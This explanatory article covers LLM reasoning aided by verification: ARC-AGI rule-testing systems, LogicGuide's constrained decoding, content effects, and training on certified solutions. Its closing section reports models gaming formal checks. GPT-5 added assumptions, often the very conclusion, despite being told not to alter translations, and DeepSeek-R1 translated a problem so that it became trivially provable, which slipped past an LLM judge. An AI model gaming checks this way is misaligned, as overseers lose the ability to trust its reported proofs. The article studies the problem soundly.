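Several later systems also have a language model propose rules or programs and test them on the examples, though they don't necessarily descend from Hypothesis Search. The results below come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The ARC Prize Foundation tested these systems itself on hidden tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues used public training tasks in 2023, so the scores are not comparable.

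| System | Date | What the model writes | Benchmark | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Ryan Greenblatt | June 2024 | Thousands of programs per task, with revisions | ARC-AGI-1 | 43.0% | \$40,000 |
| Jeremy Berman | December 2024 | Programs, improved over several generations | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | \$2,900 |
| Eric Pang | September 2025 | A growing library of programs | ARC-AGI-2 | 26.0% | \$476 |
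| Jeremy Berman | September 2025 | Rules in words, improved over several generations | ARC-AGI-2 | 29.4% | \$3,648 |

Berman's second system wrote its rules in words instead of code, so a model had to apply them to the grids itself. GPT-4 had been bad at this in 2023, but the newer Grok-4 was evidently much better. According to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), the system also scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1. Pang's programs scored 77.1%, at an estimated \$2.56 per task. On ARC-AGI-2, Pang's programs scored slightly lower than Berman's rules for about an eighth of the cost, so rules in words had no clear advantage.

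By the end of 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was largely solved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on the private tasks in the contest results of December 4, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed the contest's target of 85%. The rules of ARC Prize (2026) barred internet access, so the entries could not call models such as GPT or Claude. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation (adjusting a system while it works on a new task). He doesn't describe Chen's method, so the score is not evidence for or against stating rules explicitly.

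Testing rules against examples is more visible in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games launched in March 2026. The player gets a grid and a set of legal actions but no instructions, and must work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. Ryan Brown's agent Retrodict records every frame of the game, and a proposed rule must reproduce that history before the agent acts on it. Hypothesis Search uses the same check, but Retrodict can also get new examples by acting. If two rules fit everything so far, it can try a move for which they predict different results. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games. A simpler coding agent that builds and checks a Python model of each game scored 99.0%.

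In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (2026), Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against the recorded history and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.33% in the standard set-up. Testing the rules may not explain all of the gain. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it tripled GPT-5.6's scores by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condensing long conversations. But tripling 13.33% would give only about 40%, so the rest of Zeng and colleagues' method probably mattered too.

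More elaborate tools do not always help. In mid-2026, an agent from the company Tufa Labs won a prize for ARC-AGI-3 agents by having a small model write and run Python as it played. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the model did worse with the team's hand-built tools than when it improvised.

The strongest models now work out rules without a special system for testing them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in the standard set-up, where it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when its reasoning was also preserved between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote the rules of unfamiliar games in logical form and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning its moves. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% in the standard set-up and 100% with preserved reasoning, while Claude Fable 5.2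 had the highest score in the standard set-up, 81.2%.

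## LogicGuide: restricting a model to valid deductions

A logic system gives a stronger guarantee than tests or examples, because any conclusion it derives is true if the assumptions are. LogicGuide uses such a system to find the valid deductions, and the language model chooses its next step only from those.

### Guides and constrained decoding

When a language model uses a calculator, it sends in a calculation and gets back one answer. Poesia and colleagues wanted a tool for a different question: what can the model validly infer next? This usually has several answers, which depend on what the model has already inferred. They call a tool of this kind a guide. If $S$ is the set of all possible strings of text and $S^*$ is the set of all finite sequences of such strings, a guide is a function

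$$g: S^* \to \mathcal{P}(S)$$

where $\mathcal{P}(S)$ is the collection of all sets of strings. The function takes the strings that the model has already chosen under the guide and returns the set of strings allowed next.

The model switches the guide on and off by itself. It writes ordinary text until it produces two opening square brackets, and the guide then applies until the closing brackets. In between, the software uses constrained decoding, which means that it blocks every token that cannot lead to an allowed string. If $A$ is the set of tokens that remain and $P(t)$ is the model's original probability for token $t$, the new probability is

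$$P'(t)=\frac{P(t)}{\sum_{a\in A}P(a)}\quad\text{for } t\in A$$

and zero for every other token. Suppose the model gives 60% to a token that would begin an invalid deduction, and 30% and 10% to two tokens that would begin valid ones. After the software blocks the first, the other two have probabilities of 75% and 25%.

This works with any model whose token probabilities the software can adjust, including the OpenAI models of 2023. With the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo, the software had to interrupt the model's message to correct a violation. The model sometimes responded by putting an apology for the incomplete message inside the brackets, where an apology is never valid. It nearly always recovered, and got stuck in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

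A guide for logic needs a list of the valid next steps, which most proof systems don't provide. They check what a user types, which could be any of infinitely many things. In Peano, LogicGuide's logic system, each step applies one known rule to things that already have names. There are only finitely many such combinations, so Peano can list every possible next step. Goodman describes this as turning mathematics into a game with a finite number of moves at each turn. His group originally wanted such a game so a program could learn to prove theorems much as other programs had learned to play Go.

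### The six actions in an example

Suppose a library has these rules. Anyone who has borrowed the atlas is a member. Members get the newsletter. Members do not pay fines. Ada has borrowed the atlas, and the question is whether it is true or false that she pays fines. Without the brackets and the English text around it, a solution with LogicGuide could look like this:

```
object: ada
object: atlas
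relation: borrowed
prop: member
prop: subscribed
prop: fined
axiom: (borrowed ada atlas)
axiom: (borrowed 'x atlas) -> (member 'x)
axiom: (member 'x) -> (subscribed 'x)
axiom: (member 'x) -> (not (fined 'x))
goal: (fined ada)
infer: (member ada)
infer: (not (fined ada))
```

An `object` is a particular person or thing, a `prop` is a property that one object can have, and a `relation` holds between two objects. Each `axiom` is an assumption, in which `'x` stands for anyone or anything. The `goal` is the claim to prove or disprove, and each `infer` is a deduction. For the first five actions, the guide requires only a well-formed expression, but for `infer` it allows only the deductions on Peano's list.

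At the first `infer`, that list contains only `(member ada)`. Once the model has written this, it can infer either `(subscribed ada)` or `(not (fined ada))`. Both are valid, but only the second answers the question. The model then writes "false" as its final answer, which is outside the brackets, so nothing forces it to agree with the proof.

Now suppose the model overlooks the word "not" when it translates the rule about fines:

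```
axiom: (member 'x) -> (fined 'x)
```

Peano now allows `(fined ada)`, and the model answers "true". Every deduction follows from the axioms, but the answer is a false positive because the formalization includes an axiom that contradicts the library's rule. Peano works only with the formal text, so it cannot detect this error.

### Accuracy and failures

Poesia and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smaller open model LLaMA 13B, all now long out of date. Most of the problems came from PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, two collections of true-or-false questions that take up to five deductions to answer. One part of PrOntoQA has rules that agree with common sense, another has false rules such as "Every composite number is prime", and a third uses invented words, as in "Every wumpus is feisty". ProofWriter uses ordinary words but random rules.

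With LogicGuide, the two GPT models were nearly perfect on PrOntoQA, and their accuracy on ProofWriter rose from chance to 80%. The guide helped more on longer problems, where a single invalid step can ruin the solution. On problems with five deductions, the best guided models did at least as well as GPT-4 without a guide.

With LogicGuide, LLaMA 13B gained between 10 and 20 percentage points on the PrOntoQA problems with false or invented rules, but it did worse on ProofWriter and on the PrOntoQA problems with true rules. Its formalizations of ProofWriter problems were often inconsistent. It could answer the PrOntoQA problems with true rules from common sense, so formalizing them only added opportunities for error.

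The team also wrote DeontiQA, 60 problems about what a calendar assistant may, must or must not do. In one problem, yearly events are long, long events have high priority for Carol, and nobody has to set a reminder days ahead for a high-priority event. So Carol doesn't have to set one for the yearly team-building event, although common sense might suggest she does. The guide raised GPT-3's score from 61.6% to 80.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 66.7% to 78.3%. These gains amount to 11 and seven problems, so they are encouraging but imprecise. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) has since introduced a larger benchmark of 640 problems in deontic logic, the logic of permission and obligation.

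Guided models still formalized some statements incorrectly, which was one of their two main kinds of failure. LLaMA, for example, wrote "the dog sees the cat" as a relation between two animals in one place and as a property of the dog in another. Both expressions are well-formed, but Peano treats them as unrelated, so the proof could not continue. Such mistakes usually kept the model from reaching a conclusion rather than leading it to a wrong one. Only 1.6% of guided solutions formally derived a wrong answer, mostly because the model had dropped a negation.

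The guide prevents malformed expressions. In an ablation on 400 problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote its formalizations without constraints and made errors such as unbalanced parentheses in 11.5% of them.

The other main failure was poor planning. A model could make one valid deduction after another without reaching the goal, because Peano's list does not indicate which deductions are useful. When no deductions remained, the guide wrote "nothing", and the models abstained in 78% of these cases, with answers such as "Unknown", although the worked examples in the prompt had not shown them how to do this. Without the guide, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained 9% of the time, and the other models never did. All of these problems had a definite answer, so abstaining was still a failure, but it is less misleading than a guess that looks like a conclusion.

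A search program can help with planning. *LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) has a language model start from one known fact, select the rules that might apply to it and make one deduction at a time. The program goes back when it reaches a dead end, and stores every derived fact so that later attempts can use it. With this method, GPT-4o found a correct proof for 95.6% of problems from five collections, compared with 72.0% using an ordinary chain of thought. The researchers checked the proofs by hand, so a right answer without a valid proof did not count.

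LogicTree also orders its search, first trying the facts and rules that share the most words with the rest of the problem, as measured by a simple language-processing program. On ProofWriter, this cut the average number of steps from 47.0 to 23.5 and raised accuracy from 91.7% to 97.0%. However, a language model makes the deductions in LogicTree, so they are not guaranteed to be valid. LogicTree is also designed for problems that already list their facts and rules separately, which real documents seldom do.

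### Content effects

People judge an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Psychologists call this a content effect, and language models show it as well. Poesia and colleagues use this example:

- Some librarians are happy people.
- Some happy people are healthy people.
- Therefore, some librarians are healthy people.

The conclusion is plausible but does not follow, because the happy librarians and the happy people who are healthy could be entirely different people.

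When conclusions agreed with common sense, the unguided models tended to accept every argument, so their accuracy was close to chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did slightly better, at 60%. With LogicGuide, both GPT models were nearly perfect whether the conclusions were plausible, implausible or about invented things. LLaMA 13B rose from near chance to between 60% and 77%. LLaMA often translated "some X are Y" as "every X is Y".

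The researchers expected a model's beliefs to interfere less with translating a sentence than with reasoning from it, and the results support this. But beliefs could still interfere after a valid deduction. In one problem, whose rules made Sam both a sheep and a snake, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly derived that Sam was a sheep, then objected that Sam was a snake and refused to continue.

The best models now show little of this effect on simple arguments, even without a guide. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 100% of them correctly when logic and plausibility agreed and 98.6% when they conflicted. The small Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% and 35.2%.

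The gap for Llama 3.2 3B probably overstates its content effect. Poddar and colleagues counted conclusions with nonsense words as implausible, so most of the arguments in the "conflict" group were valid but had implausible or meaningless conclusions. Their totals imply that a model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 78% when logic and plausibility agreed and 26% when they conflicted. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, calling only 16.2% of the valid arguments valid.

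Models can give wrong reasons for right answers. In *An AI Monkey Gets Grapes for Sure* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 93.4% of 256 logic problems when they were written in ordinary words and 100% when they were written with long random symbols. Even with the symbols, about 10% of its correct judgments came with a wrong explanation. Current models are stronger than GPT-5, so these figures may be out of date.

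Some researchers still leave it to a logic system to determine whether an argument is valid. In *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a language model translates each argument into formal logic and the theorem prover Prover9 checks its validity. Unlike in LogicGuide, the language model does no reasoning after the translation.

### Training a model on certified solutions

A model using LogicGuide still writes out its own reasoning, which researchers can use to train it. They did this with STaR, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on its own solutions that reached the right answer, then repeats the process with the improved model. STaR had earlier raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a weak open model, on common-sense questions from about 36% to 68.8%.

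The easier the questions are to guess, the more flawed solutions the model learns from. Suppose a model solves a share $s$ of the problems by sound reasoning and guesses on the rest, with a probability $c$ of being right each time. The share of flawed solutions in its training data is then

$$\frac{c(1-s)}{s+c(1-s)}$$

Suppose the model reasons soundly on 20% of questions. If the questions are true-or-false, $c=1/2$ and two-thirds of the training solutions are flawed. If only one guess in a thousand is right, as might happen in arithmetic, about 0.4% of them are flawed.

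Poesia and colleagues compared three ways of selecting LLaMA 13B's own solutions to train it on. In each of two rounds, the model attempted 200 PrOntoQA problems. Training on unguided solutions with a right answer did not meaningfully improve accuracy. Training on guided solutions with a right answer raised accuracy on new problems from 72% to 80% after one round. Some of these solutions ended in a lucky guess, because the guide does not control the final answer. Training only on certified solutions, in which the model had also formally proved or disproved its goal, raised accuracy to as much as 86%.

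The researchers then tested whether such training helps with problems that are hard to formalize. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 correct solutions to PrOntoQA and ProofWriter problems and tested it without the guide on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions from exams such as the American law school admission test.

| Training of GPT-3.5 Turbo | Score on ReClor |
|---|---:|
| No additional training | 52.5% |
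| 120 solutions written without the guide | 58.3% |
| 120 solutions written with the guide | 65% |

The three versions ranked similarly on six legal tasks. After training, the model also wrote shorter reasoning that resembled its solutions to the artificial problems. The advantage of guided solutions is less certain than it looks in the table. The scores exactly match 63, 70 and 78 right answers out of 120. If the test was that small, the guide added only eight right answers, which could be chance.

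### Whether a formalization means the right thing

The 1.6% of solutions that formally derived a wrong answer do not include every wrong formalization, because a mistranslated assumption can also lead to the right answer. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such cases in work by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean, a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that software can check. Lean normally checks a finished proof, whereas Peano lists the valid steps in advance.

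When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic sign that they distorted problems to get a proof. The models often answered "uncertain", but their true-or-false answers were right 94% to 98% of the time. In another set-up, the models first translated the problem and then had to prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 broke this rule by adding assumptions in 107 of 909 attempts. In most of these, it added the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

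DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed a translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a further assumption connecting Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated both sentences identically, after writing in its reasoning that this would make the theorem trivial. Lean accepted the proof, and the answer was correct. Software can detect added assumptions by comparing the two versions of a translation, but this mistranslation also escaped the language model that the researchers used as a judge.

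Mathematics has the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, attains its maximum. For a function $f$ on a set $K$, the formal statement should be

$$\exists x\in K\;\forall y\in K:\; f(y)\le f(x)$$

which means that some point $x$ has a value at least as high as every other point. If a model reverses the order, the statement becomes

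$$\forall y\in K\;\exists x\in K:\; f(y)\le f(x)$$

This is true of any function, because $x$ can be the same point as $y$. Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would not establish anything about maxima. Even a literal translation would be false, because the English sentence omits the condition that the set must contain at least one point.

Automatic checks catch only some of these mistakes. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes the development of a system that translates theorems into Lean. Its checks at first accepted an empty file. After that was fixed, they accepted a file that defined a mathematical concept simply as "true". Later they accepted files that had correct definitions but left out the theorem or stated only half of it. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) points out that one theorem can have several correct translations, so comparing a translation with a reference answer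 is not a general solution.

A recent AI proof shows how work is divided between Lean and people. In December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the conjecture that any smooth space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one counterexample, which is enough for a disproof. The accompanying papers also conclude that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the Lean proof does not cover this.

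Once Lean has verified a proof, mathematicians only have to read the theorem and its definitions, to make sure that terms such as "smooth" and "sphere" have their usual meanings. This can take longer than producing the proof. OpenAI released results on hundreds of open problems on October 6, 2026, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).
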